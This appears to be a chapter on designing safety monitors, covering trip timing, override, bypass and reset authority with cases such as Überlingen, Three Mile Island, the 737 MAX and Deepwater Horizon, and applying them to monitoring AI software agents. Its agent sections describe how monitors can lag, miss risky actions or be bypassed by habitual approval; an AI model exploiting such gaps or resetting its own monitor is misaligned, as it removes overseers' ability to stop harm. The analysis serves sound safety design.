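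Nuclear regulators usually assume that operators need many minutes to diagnose a fault and respond. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic protection for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, with no human help needed during that time. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times for operators to diagnose an event and carry out each action. If an accident analysis leaves less time than the minimum, the designer cannot rely on an operator, even if trained crews have responded faster in a simulator. The minimums assume worst-case human performance, which suits reactors because automatic systems can shut down the chain reaction and start the cooling, giving operators time to think.

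There is rarely that much time in an F-16. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft whose student pilot lost consciousness in 2016 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit warning sounded just above 11,000 feet, and the automatic recovery began at about 9,000. At that rate of descent, even a conscious pilot would have had only about two seconds between the warning and the recovery.

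Some monitors try to give a person enough time to act by predicting the danger. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) developed an alert that signals test pilots to abandon a manoeuvre before the aircraft exceeds a limit. The software uses the three most recent readings to predict the aircraft's condition 0.25 seconds ahead, then compares the prediction with simulations of safe and unsafe flights.

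The designer sets a limit on the share of dangerous flights in which the alert fails to come 0.25 seconds early. The software uses the scores of past dangerous flights to set an alert threshold that keeps the expected share below that limit. With the 50 dangerous flights in the experiment, the smallest share it can guarantee without alerting all the time is one in 51, or about 2%. In tests on 500 simulated flights, the alert stayed within its limits. The guarantee does not cover false alerts, which the researchers measured separately.

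A quarter of a second is probably too short for a pilot to act on an alert. People need about that long to react to even a simple, expected signal, and the aircraft then takes time to respond to the controls. The same method could give an earlier warning, but predictions further ahead are less certain, so the software would probably have to give more false alerts to keep the same limit on missed ones. The result is a proof of concept for predicting danger, but it doesn't show that pilots could act on the alerts in time.

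### The deadline for a software agent

A monitor for a software agent often has until the agent's next irreversible action to prevent harm. For example, an agent might copy customer records to a new database, compare the copies with the originals and then permanently delete the originals. If some copies are wrong, the monitor can take a minute or an hour to find the mistake, as long as it finds it before the deletion.

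A monitor can check the agent's actions in three ways. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are irreversible, and each check takes two seconds.

| When the monitor checks | Delay to the agent each day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 5.6 hours | Slows all of the agent's work |
| Only before irreversible actions | 3.3 minutes | May miss problems that developed in earlier steps |
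| In parallel, while the agent continues | None | May finish after the harm is done |

Checking before every action gives the strongest protection against a single bad command, but most of the delay comes from checking actions that someone could undo. Checking only before irreversible actions is much faster. However, a deletion, for example, may look reasonable by itself, and the monitor will detect the danger only if it has a record that an earlier attempt to copy the data failed.

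A parallel monitor can follow the whole sequence without slowing the agent, but the agent may get well ahead of it. If the agent takes 10 actions a second, it will take 20 more during a two-second check. This may be acceptable if all 20 are reversible, but one irreversible action is enough to cause harm.

These methods work better together. The monitor can review reversible actions in parallel and hold each irreversible action until it has reviewed all earlier actions. If the monitor has enough computing power to keep up, it checks all 10,000 actions and the agent still waits only about 3.3 minutes a day. If a review takes too long, the irreversible action stays on hold. This is a time limit of the kind described earlier, so a slow monitor will cause false trips.

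The arrangement depends on knowing which actions are irreversible, and this is not always obvious. An agent can correct a wrong price in an online shop, but customers may already have bought at that price. Designers who are unsure whether an action is reversible should treat it as irreversible, even though this adds some delay.

They can also keep some actions reversible for longer. An email system can hold outgoing messages for a minute, and a database can keep deleted records for 30 days. This extends the time to harm, perhaps enough for a person to review the action. But a delay can cause harm when the agent's work is urgent. If an agent is disconnecting a computer that an attacker has taken over, holding the command for a minute gives the attacker another minute inside the network.

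## Who may trip, override and reset

When a monitor holds an agent's urgent command for review, the engineer on duty may want to release the command at once. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the engineer can do that, and whether the engineer can switch the monitor off or change its settings.

### Five powers

Authority over a monitor consists of five powers, each of which can be held by a different person or system. The table compares the F-16's Auto GCAS with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry to avoid hitting each other. TCAS falls between an alarm and a monitor because it chooses a manoeuvre, such as a climb, but normally leaves the pilot to fly it.

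| Power | What the holder can do | Auto GCAS | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Start an intervention | The monitor | The software gives the order and the pilot carries it out |
| Override | Countermand one trip | The pilot | The pilot, if obeying would be dangerous |
| Bypass | Disable the monitor for a period | The pilot | The pilot, after certain failures |
| Reset | Return control after a trip | The monitor, once the path is clear | The pilot, once the software announces "clear of conflict" |
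| Change thresholds | Alter when the monitor trips | Engineers, though the pilot can choose between two settings | Standards bodies and regulators |

An override affects one trip, and the person who makes it is usually watching the result. A bypass also blocks later trips, which may come when nobody is watching. Changing a threshold can have the same effect as a bypass without appearing to switch anything off. Operators who cannot bypass a pressure trip can still disable it in practice if they can raise its limit from 10 bar to 100.

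People can also bypass a monitor by mistake. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a study for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 122,068 airline flights over two weeks. On 696 of them, TCAS was in a mode that shows nearby traffic but gives no orders to avoid it. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode by mistake.

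The power to trip can usually go to more people than the other four powers, at least where stopping is safe. IEC 61511 normally requires a way to operate the shutdown valves manually, independent of the logic solver. This lets an operator who sees a leak stop the plant even if every sensor reads normal, but it doesn't let them keep the plant running when the sensors trigger a shutdown.

### Hard and soft limits

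A hard limit gives the operator no power to override. A soft limit resists the operator but yields to enough effort.

Airbus airliners use hard limits. The A330's flight control computers can follow three sets of rules, or "laws", according to extracts from an accident report reproduced by Albright, a pilot who writes about aviation safety. In normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within fixed limits on its bank, pitch, speed, g-force and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the air. For example, they are designed to limit the aircraft to about 2.5 g however hard the pilot pulls back.

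Boeing's 777 uses soft limits. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

The case for soft limits is that a pilot may need to damage the aircraft to save it. In February 1985 a Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice the load it was designed to withstand in service. The aircraft lost parts of its tail but landed safely. But the dive began when the aircraft rolled over after an engine lost power, so a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented it.

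Hard limits make emergency manoeuvres simpler. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling or breaking. With a soft limit, the pilot has to make that judgement while pulling against the resistance of the controls.

Airbus's limits are hard only while the computers treat their information as reliable. After certain failures, the computers switch to alternate law, which removes some of the protections. After further failures, they switch to direct law, which removes the rest and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the pilot's inputs. This automatic bypass helps only if the computers detect the failure.

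For a software agent, a hard limit might be an account without permission to delete backups. A soft limit might let the agent delete them after an engineer types the name of the backup to confirm. The hard limit is better if no legitimate task requires the deletion. If one does, an engineer will need a way around the limit and may remove more protection than the task requires.

### Must a person always be able to override?

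Many people think that a person should always have the final say over a machine. For a monitor, the argument rests on three premises:

1. The person knows something relevant that the monitor does not.
2. The person has time to use that knowledge.
3. The person is not the source of the danger.

An override can correct the monitor's mistakes if all three conditions are true. The unconscious F-16 pilot met none of them, because he knew nothing, could not act, and was the reason the aircraft was diving.

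Even a well-informed person will sometimes override a correct trip. Let p now be the share of trips that are correct, with B and C as before for the harm a correct trip averts and the cost of a false one. If the person overrides a fraction a of false trips and a fraction b of correct ones, the power to override is worth having when

(1 − p)aC > pbB

Suppose half of all trips are false, a false trip costs $1 million and a correct one averts $50 million of harm. A person who overrides 90% of false trips saves an average of $450,000 per trip. But if they also override 5% of correct trips, those mistakes lose an average of $1.25 million per trip. Allowing this person to override trips reduces total losses only if they override fewer than 1.8% of correct ones.

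### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were flying on crossing routes at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
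|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts to descend; its TCAS orders a climb, and the Boeing's orders a descent |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |
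| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's TCAS orders a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew had followed the controller, while the Boeing's had followed TCAS.

The controller had less information than the monitor. He did not know about the TCAS orders, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had removed the visual conflict alert from his radar display. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by telephone.

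The second premise was also weak, because the crew received contradictory orders within seven seconds and had little time to work out which was right. The third was weak because the controller had helped create the danger by noticing the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart.

Überlingen also shows that the argument needs another premise, that nobody else is relying on the trip. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS coordinates two aircraft. The one with the lower transponder address chooses a direction first, then sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". If both crews obey, they move apart. If only one obeys, both aircraft may move the same way, as they did at Überlingen.

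The BFU concluded that the Tupolev's crew would probably have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. They did not deliberately reject automation in favour of human judgement. A copilot with no assigned duties on the flight twice pointed out the TCAS order to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew's rules prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but the operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

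In October 2002 BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This is now the general rule. *Resolution advisories* (2025), guidance from the Swiss regulator BAZL, says pilots must obey TCAS orders immediately even if they contradict air traffic control. Under the general rule, controllers cannot override TCAS, and pilots can do so only when following it would be too dangerous.

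### How often pilots comply

A rule does not ensure that people follow it. Michalski and Drozdowski used radar data from 12 months of flights in the busiest part of European airspace to examine 1,176 initial TCAS orders that lasted at least eight seconds. They judged compliance in two ways. One compared the aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed requirement, while the other allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's limited acceleration.

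| Method | Correct after 8 seconds | Correct after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirement | 38% | 55% |
| Allowing for reaction and acceleration | 55% | 54% |

Pilots followed orders to level off much more often than orders to climb or descend, for which compliance did not exceed 33% by either method. Some of the worst results came from crews in level flight, who had to leave a steady altitude to obey. By the more generous method, only two of 38 such crews complied fully with an order to climb or descend after eight seconds, and 24 did not respond at all.

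Most failures were probably not deliberate overrides. By the more generous method, another 31% of pilots were manoeuvring in the right direction after eight seconds, but too weakly, and only 1% were moving the wrong way. The study did not investigate the pilots' reasons. Some may have seen the other aircraft and decided they were safe.

Low compliance matters because TCAS assumes that pilots respond after five seconds. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that it reduces collision risk about 62-fold if both aircraft have it and their pilots respond, but only about 8-fold if one aircraft has it. As a rough calculation, suppose each pilot independently responds 55% of the time, and an aircraft whose pilot does not respond is like one without TCAS. The remaining risk is

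0.55² / 62 + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 8 + 0.45² = 0.27

so the reduction is less than 4-fold. If weak responses count as full ones, 86% of pilots respond and the reduction is about 16-fold. The true figure depends on how much a weak response helps and whether pilots respond more often when the danger is real.

One remedy, which Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends, is a function that links TCAS to the autopilot so that the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. The aircraft then follows the order by default, unless the pilot deliberately disconnects the autopilot.

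### Three Mile Island

The pilots near Überlingen had seconds to decide, but more time does not guarantee a better decision. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. Less than three minutes after that, the operators stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

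They did this because a gauge showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill completely. But the gauge did not show how much water covered the fuel. A light on the control panel also suggested that the relief valve had closed, although it showed only that the valve was no longer receiving the signal to open.

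Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room.

The operators had not caused the leak, and they had more time than a pilot does. The argument for an override starts from the premise that operators know better than the automatic system. These operators believed they did, but they were wrong. Removing their control over the pumps altogether would have created other risks, because too much water can also damage a plant.

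The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by instructing plants of this design to keep the emergency pumps running until specific conditions showed that the reactor had enough cooling. One set of conditions was at least 20 minutes of pumping and water at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. Operators could still use the override to stop the pumps, but a high reading on one gauge was no longer a sufficient reason to do so.

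### When the monitor is the danger

An override matters most when the monitor itself puts people in danger. On Boeing's 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. Boeing added it so the aircraft's handling would meet certification requirements. MCAS worked like a monitor, overriding the pilot's control when a measurement passed a limit, but it relied on a single sensor.

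On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157.

Pilots could reverse each MCAS movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped the automatic system from moving the tail in the nose-down direction. Boeing disabled that protection for MCAS because it would have prevented MCAS from working.

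Pilots could also bypass MCAS by cutting electrical power to the motor that moved the tail, but Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain MCAS before the first crash. Boeing assumed crews would recognise the problem within seconds as a familiar fault, but the same bad sensor set off several other warnings. The Ethiopian crew cut the power but could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They then appear to have restored the power, and MCAS acted again.

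Qantas Flight 72 shows that a monitor with several sensors can also fail. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that one of the plane's three air data units began to send brief false readings, or spikes.

The flight control computers compared the angle of attack from all three units. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through.

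The computers responded by pushing the nose down. According to the extracts Albright reproduces, the captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and fell 150 feet in that time. It pitched down again less than three minutes later. The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew, many of whom hit the ceiling because they were not wearing seat belts.

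The first and third premises were true of the captain. The weather was clear, he had compared his unreliable display with the others, and he had not caused the dive. But the hard limit gave him no immediate way to act on what he knew. Flight 72 is strong evidence that a hard limit can cause harm, but it does not show that soft limits would be safer overall, because Airbus A330s and A340s had flown over 28 million hours with no other known dive of this kind.

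### Making the monitor less dangerous

Designers can limit what a monitor can do. MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time, but had no effective limit on how often. Two full movements without a correction could take the tail close to the end of its travel. Boeing's redesign, which U.S. regulators approved in November 2020, lets MCAS act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also keeps MCAS from moving the tail so far that the pilot cannot counter it by pulling on the column.

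A monitor that can move the controls only slightly may be too weak to prevent a real accident. Auto GCAS could not pull an F-16 out of a dive with a gentle correction. A monitor given a lot of authority therefore needs better evidence before it acts.

The redesigned MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and stays inactive if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, because two sensors are not enough to identify which one is wrong. Staying inactive is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. If a system becomes dangerous when its monitor is inactive, it needs a third sensor or another source of evidence.

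Flight 72 already had three sources, so the weakness was in how the computers combined them. According to the ATSB (2011), Airbus redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it.

A unit's built-in tests can stop some false data before it reaches the monitor. On Flight 72, the faulty unit probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, then sent the result as valid. Its tests covered almost every expected fault but not this one. Designers should therefore also check a unit's readings outside the unit itself, for instance by rejecting changes too fast to be physically possible.

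Several monitors or people may still give conflicting orders, so designers need a rule for which order takes precedence. The rule should cover every combination that could occur, and everyone involved should know it in advance. The overruled party should also be told immediately. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 23 seconds after the order, and the controller did not hear the report. The BFU pointed out that an automatic message to the ground could avoid such delays.

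### Who resets the monitor

A reset is simple when the monitor can reliably detect that the danger has passed. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* tells pilots to return to their assigned altitude as soon as TCAS announces "clear of conflict" and to inform the controller. The pilot doesn't need to investigate first, because the other aircraft is no longer a threat.

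The absence of an alarm after a reset can be weak evidence that the fault is gone. After Flight 72's first dive, the crew correctly followed a procedure to switch one flight control computer off and on again, which cleared its fault message. But the computer had received bad data from a faulty air data unit, which the procedure left running. The unit kept sending data spikes, and the aircraft soon dived again.

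The aircraft in the Lion Air crash had the same problem on its previous flight. That crew regained control by cutting power to the tail motor and landed safely. Their report to maintenance staff left out important details, including their use of the cut-off switches. Engineers worked on the aircraft and released it for the flight that crashed the next morning.

The software agent from the earlier example shows how much evidence a reset may need. The chance that an action is harmful is one in 10,000 before the monitor trips and 8% after. An engineer who resets the agent without investigating therefore accepts about 800 times the usual risk. Suppose the engineer's check clears 95% of harmless actions and wrongly clears 5% of harmful ones. If the action passes the check, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 0.5%.

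The right person to reset a monitor depends on what is known about the trip:

| Situation | Who should reset | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The danger has clearly passed | The monitor or the operator | A release condition stricter than the trip condition |
| The trip appears to be false | The operator | An independent measurement that shows no danger |
| The cause is unknown, or the same trip has recurred | Someone not responsible for output | An explanation of the trip and a test of the repair |
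| The monitor itself has failed | A maintenance engineer | A test of the whole function, from sensor to fallback |

When the cause of a trip is unknown, it is useful to have an independent person decide whether to reset, because an operator who is losing production has a reason to believe the trip was false. Waiting for that person can make a false trip last longer, so a plant that trips at night may need a qualified person on call. A software agent can supply evidence, but it should never reset its own monitor, because its own behaviour may be the danger.

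### AI hosted by a supplier

Many organisations use AI models that run on a supplier's computers. The agent's operator and the model's supplier may be in different countries, and regulators may have authority over either. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission require a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Each of these parties can stop the system, but they have different information.

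| Party | What it can stop | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model, for one customer or for all | Which tasks are half finished |
| Operator | The agent, its accounts and its connections | Problems that other customers have found |
| Regulator | A model or one of its uses, by legal order | What the agent is doing at that moment |

If any one of three parties can stop the system alone, the arrangement resembles one-out-of-three voting, and the false stops add up. If each party wrongly stopped the system once in ten years, it would stop without cause about once every three years. Requiring two parties to agree would prevent most of these false stops, but it would also delay necessary stops while the parties contacted each other.

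A supplier's stop can also affect thousands of customers at once. It may be harmless to a company that uses the model to draft advertisements and dangerous to a hospital that uses it to direct ambulances. The supplier cannot know the safe state of every customer's system, so the operator has to provide a fallback that works without the supplier. The operator also needs this fallback if the internet connection fails.

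A sensible division gives the operator control over immediate trips, since the operator knows which tasks the agent has under way. The supplier can stop a model that endangers many customers, giving them notice when there is time. The regulator can set minimum requirements and order a model's withdrawal. Customers may not accept this division. The Pentagon, for example, has been in dispute with AI suppliers over who sets the limits on military use.

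The parties also need to agree on which instructions take priority. An instruction to stop can take precedence over one to continue, whoever gives it, if stopping is safe. If stopping is dangerous, the instruction to stop should start the operator's fallback before it cuts off the model.

After a stop, the party that ordered it should confirm that the reason for it no longer applies, and the operator should check any half-finished work before restarting the agent. If the supplier has changed the model since the stop, the operator should also retest the monitor, because a model that writes its commands differently could cause new false trips or missed demands.

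## Why people bypass monitors

Rules about who may bypass a monitor have little effect if people bypass it without asking. People can defeat a monitor that should have stayed on by wiring around it, disabling it with an administrator's password or clicking "approve" out of habit.

### Four kinds of bypass

| Kind | Example | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised bypass | A technician disconnects a pressure transmitter for an hour to calibrate it | A permit or log entry |
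| Informal defeat | An electrician wires around a gas sensor that keeps stopping a machine | Usually none |
| Loosened threshold | An engineer keeps raising a limit until the monitor never trips | A changed setting, which resembles routine tuning |
| Habitual approval | An operator approves every action the monitor holds, without reading it | A list of approvals, which resembles careful review |

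Some authorised bypasses are unavoidable. *Functional Safety: Finding the right balance* (Vaudrey and de Salis, 2017) gives the example of a pump with a low-pressure trip. The pressure is always low before the pump starts, so operators have to disable the trip briefly to start it.

The last two kinds of bypass, setting a limit too high and approving requests out of habit, are harder to notice because the monitor still appears to work. A pressure trip with its limit set too high will pass a test of its wiring and valve. Habitual approval, which occurs among some users of coding agents, doesn't even change the limit.

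Operators can also weaken a monitor by relying on it too much. Vaudrey and de Salis often see operators fill a tank by waiting for the high-level trip to stop the flow, as operators did at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. If they fill the tank once a week, the trip has to work 52 times a year. A trip that fails 0.5% of the times it is needed would then fail about once every four years, compared with once in 2,000 years if it were needed once a decade.

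### Why a bypass seems reasonable

Suppose a plant's pressure trip is needed on average once in ten years. If an operator bypasses it for an eight-hour shift, the chance that it will be needed during the shift is about one in 11,000. The shift almost certainly ends well, so the operator concludes that bypassing the trip is harmless. If every shift does the same for a year, the chance that the trip will be needed at least once while bypassed is nearly 10%, though each operator has contributed only a small part of that risk.

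False trips, by contrast, are obvious to everyone on duty. Let r be the number of false trips a year, C the cost of each, D the number of demands a year and B the average harm from an unprotected demand. A bypass saves money on average when

rC > DB

Suppose a false trip costs $216,000, the earlier figure for a six-hour stop at a consumer-goods plant, and an unprotected demand causes a $500 million accident. With one demand in ten years, DB is $50 million a year, and a bypass saves money only if the monitor trips falsely more than 231 times a year. If the plant also has a relief valve that prevents 99 of every 100 accidents, B falls to $5 million, and a bypass saves money with more than about two false trips a year.

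The relief valve therefore makes bypassing the trip seem less risky. But the person responsible for the relief valve may reason the same way and postpone its maintenance because the plant has a trip. Each decision is reasonable only if the other safeguard works.

The formula also explains why slow resets encourage bypasses. If operators could restart the plant in 20 minutes instead of six hours, C would fall to $12,000, and it would take about 42 false trips a year to justify a bypass.

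Operators rarely do this calculation. A false trip disrupts their work immediately, often with a manager asking when production will resume, and most operators will never see the monitor prevent an accident.

Managers feel the same pressure. American coal mines must fit coal-cutting machines with monitors that shut off the power when methane reaches 2% of the air. In February 2010 the superintendent of the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia told an electrician to rewire one of these monitors so that the machine could run without it. Two months later an explosion killed 29 miners there. It started at a different machine, so the rewiring did not cause it. The superintendent later went to prison for obstructing safety regulators, and the rewiring was one of the acts he admitted.

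Adding monitors can make the problem worse. Vaudrey and de Salis argue that a plant's risk falls as it adds safety functions, then rises again when there are too many to test properly and their false trips become a burden. They mention explosion suppressors that plants disable after false activations. They sketched this curve from their experience as consultants, so it does not show how many functions are too many.

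### An experiment with false alarms and misses

Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means continuing other work while it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half the 30-second trials, the gauge left its permitted range and the student had to press a key. Three of the four groups had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected such a failure. One aid was always right, and the other two were right in 60% of trials.

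| Aid | Share of alarms that were false | Share of failures missed by the aid | Students' average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 44% | 0% | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 0% | 80% | 0.88 s |

The students whose aid gave false alarms took more than twice as long to respond as those with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms but only 35% of the false ones, which suggests they checked the gauge before answering. Students with an aid prone to misses trusted its alarms completely and responded to them in 0.37 seconds.

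False alarms also reduced students' reliance on the aid. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students had no need to watch the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet they did worse at the joystick task during silent periods than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they were watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

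They conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. Their evidence is good for the gauge task but weaker for the joystick task, where the difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. Each group had only eight students, and failures were far more common than in a real plant. The students could not switch the aid off, so the experiment measured distrust, which may lead to bypass, but not bypass itself.

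Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, varied how readily a cockpit display warned pilots of nearby traffic. When there were more false alerts, pilots complied less, as expected, but did better at their other task. Wickens and Colcombe considered the extra false alerts worth accepting because failing to warn pilots could have serious consequences.

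### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when their computers predict that two aircraft will come too close. Many of these alerts are unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route in the United States were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace to be false.

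False alarms may not always erode compliance. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for a "cry wolf" effect in radar records of 497 alerts at five facilities. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, close to the 44% in the students' experiment. Facilities with higher false-alert rates did not have more ignored alerts, slower responses or more aircraft that came too close.

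The likely explanation is that controllers did not depend on the alerts. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert came. *Human factors analysis* (2007), a study for the U.S. aviation regulator, found the same pattern, and found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. Many were so brief that either the controller must already have dealt with the problem or the aircraft must have separated without help.

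The students could check an alarm only by doing arithmetic on a confusing gauge, while controllers were already watching the aircraft. A controller also needs only a glance to dismiss a false alert. These results therefore do not imply that a plant manager will tolerate a monitor that stops production without cause half the time. The comparison between facilities is also limited because it covered only five, which may have differed in staffing, training and traffic.

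Together, the studies suggest that how people treat a monitor depends not only on its false-alarm rate but also on the consequences of each false alarm and how easy it is to check. The F-16's ignored warnings fit this pattern, since a pilot in a low-level attack has little attention to spare for checking them.

### Inhibited alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The rig's chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, told investigators that the crew kept the general alarm in "inhibited" mode. Sensors still reported gas or fire to a control panel, but they did not set off the rig-wide alarm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), Williams had discovered this about a year earlier, and his superiors told him they did not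 want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He said he last complained three days before the explosion.

The crew had an understandable reason to keep the alarm from sounding automatically throughout the rig. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from the maritime news site gCaptain, explains that smoke in a welding shop or steam from a shower can trigger a sensor, and that the crew on the bridge could still see the warning. Someone on watch could investigate a single false reading while the others slept, and rested workers are safer than exhausted ones.

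A blowout produces many true readings at once. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* argues that too few people were on watch to start all the safety systems by hand, and that an automatic response would have been faster. Inhibiting the system had replaced an automatic action with a human one, which suited small incidents but not a blowout.

The evidence about the bypass is disputed. Transocean, the rig's owner, released an inspection report from that April in which the only inhibited gas detectors were ones under repair, along with statements from crew members who had heard alarms, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. The inspection covers one point in time, so the technician's and Transocean's accounts could both be partly true. The Oil & Gas Journal's *JIT found possible operating lapses on Macondo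 rig, panel told* reports that a Coast Guard official told Congress that bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems may have made the disaster worse, though nobody has shown how many lives a working alarm would have saved.

### Cut-outs in American train control

Positive train control (PTC) is a monitor that automatically brakes a train to prevent collisions, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones, and movement through wrongly set switches. It covers nearly 59,000 route miles in the United States. If it fails during a trip, the crew may bypass it, or "cut it out," and continue under restrictions.

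Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, used records from four railroads between 2018 and 2020 to estimate that PTC was protecting trains 99.79% of the time. The figure in an earlier phase of the project was 95.23%, so the unprotected time had fallen by a factor of about 23. They also estimated that if locomotive hardware failed 2.5 times less often, the remaining unprotected time would fall by 45%.

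Better equipment thus removed most of the need for cut-outs, but the estimate depends on poor data. Help-desk staff typed many of the records by hand, and railroads classified events differently. At one railroad, more than 30% of events in early 2020 had no known cause.

In *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024), a proposed change to its rules, the Federal Railroad Administration counts about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains on which PTC failed to start in 2023 because of problems outside the locomotive. It also knew of eight outages that each affected several trains, though railroads had reported these voluntarily. The rules generally prohibit a train from leaving if PTC does not start, so an outage can strand passengers and put pressure on everyone involved to find a way around the rule.

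For *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study* (2021), Hooey, Marfise and colleagues interviewed 40 railroad employees who had sent NASA confidential reports about PTC problems. Twenty-two had experienced a failure, and all of them had to disable the system to continue. Almost half of them did not know why it had failed. When asked, all 40 employees said they had not bypassed any PTC function without permission.

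That answer is weak evidence that unauthorised bypasses are rare. The employees had volunteered, none worked for the largest freight railroads, and people may not admit to breaking a rule even in a confidential interview. The question also did not cover bypasses that a superior had ordered, because employees could truthfully say they had permission for those. In one report, a crew received orders to leave the terminal without working PTC, which was against the rules.

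Surveys can reveal bypasses that official records miss. In a survey that Germany's accident insurers published in 2006, safety specialists estimated that people bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time, though the specialists had not seen every machine. No record or survey gives a reliable total, because the best-hidden bypasses are the least likely to be counted. A low count at a plant could therefore result from poor records rather than good monitors.

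### How much protection a bypass removes

Even short bypasses can dominate a good monitor's missed demands. If people bypass a monitor for a fraction f of the time, and demands are equally likely at any time, the share of demands it misses is

f + (1 − f) × PFD

Demands may be more likely during a bypass, however, because plants often disable protections to start up or to work on equipment. For a monitor with a PFD of 0.005, the table compares demands that are as frequent during a bypass as at other times with demands that are five times as frequent.

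| Time bypassed each year | Demands missed, equally likely | Demands missed, five times as frequent during a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 hours | 0.6% | 1% |
| 3.7 days | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| 37 days | 10% | 36% |

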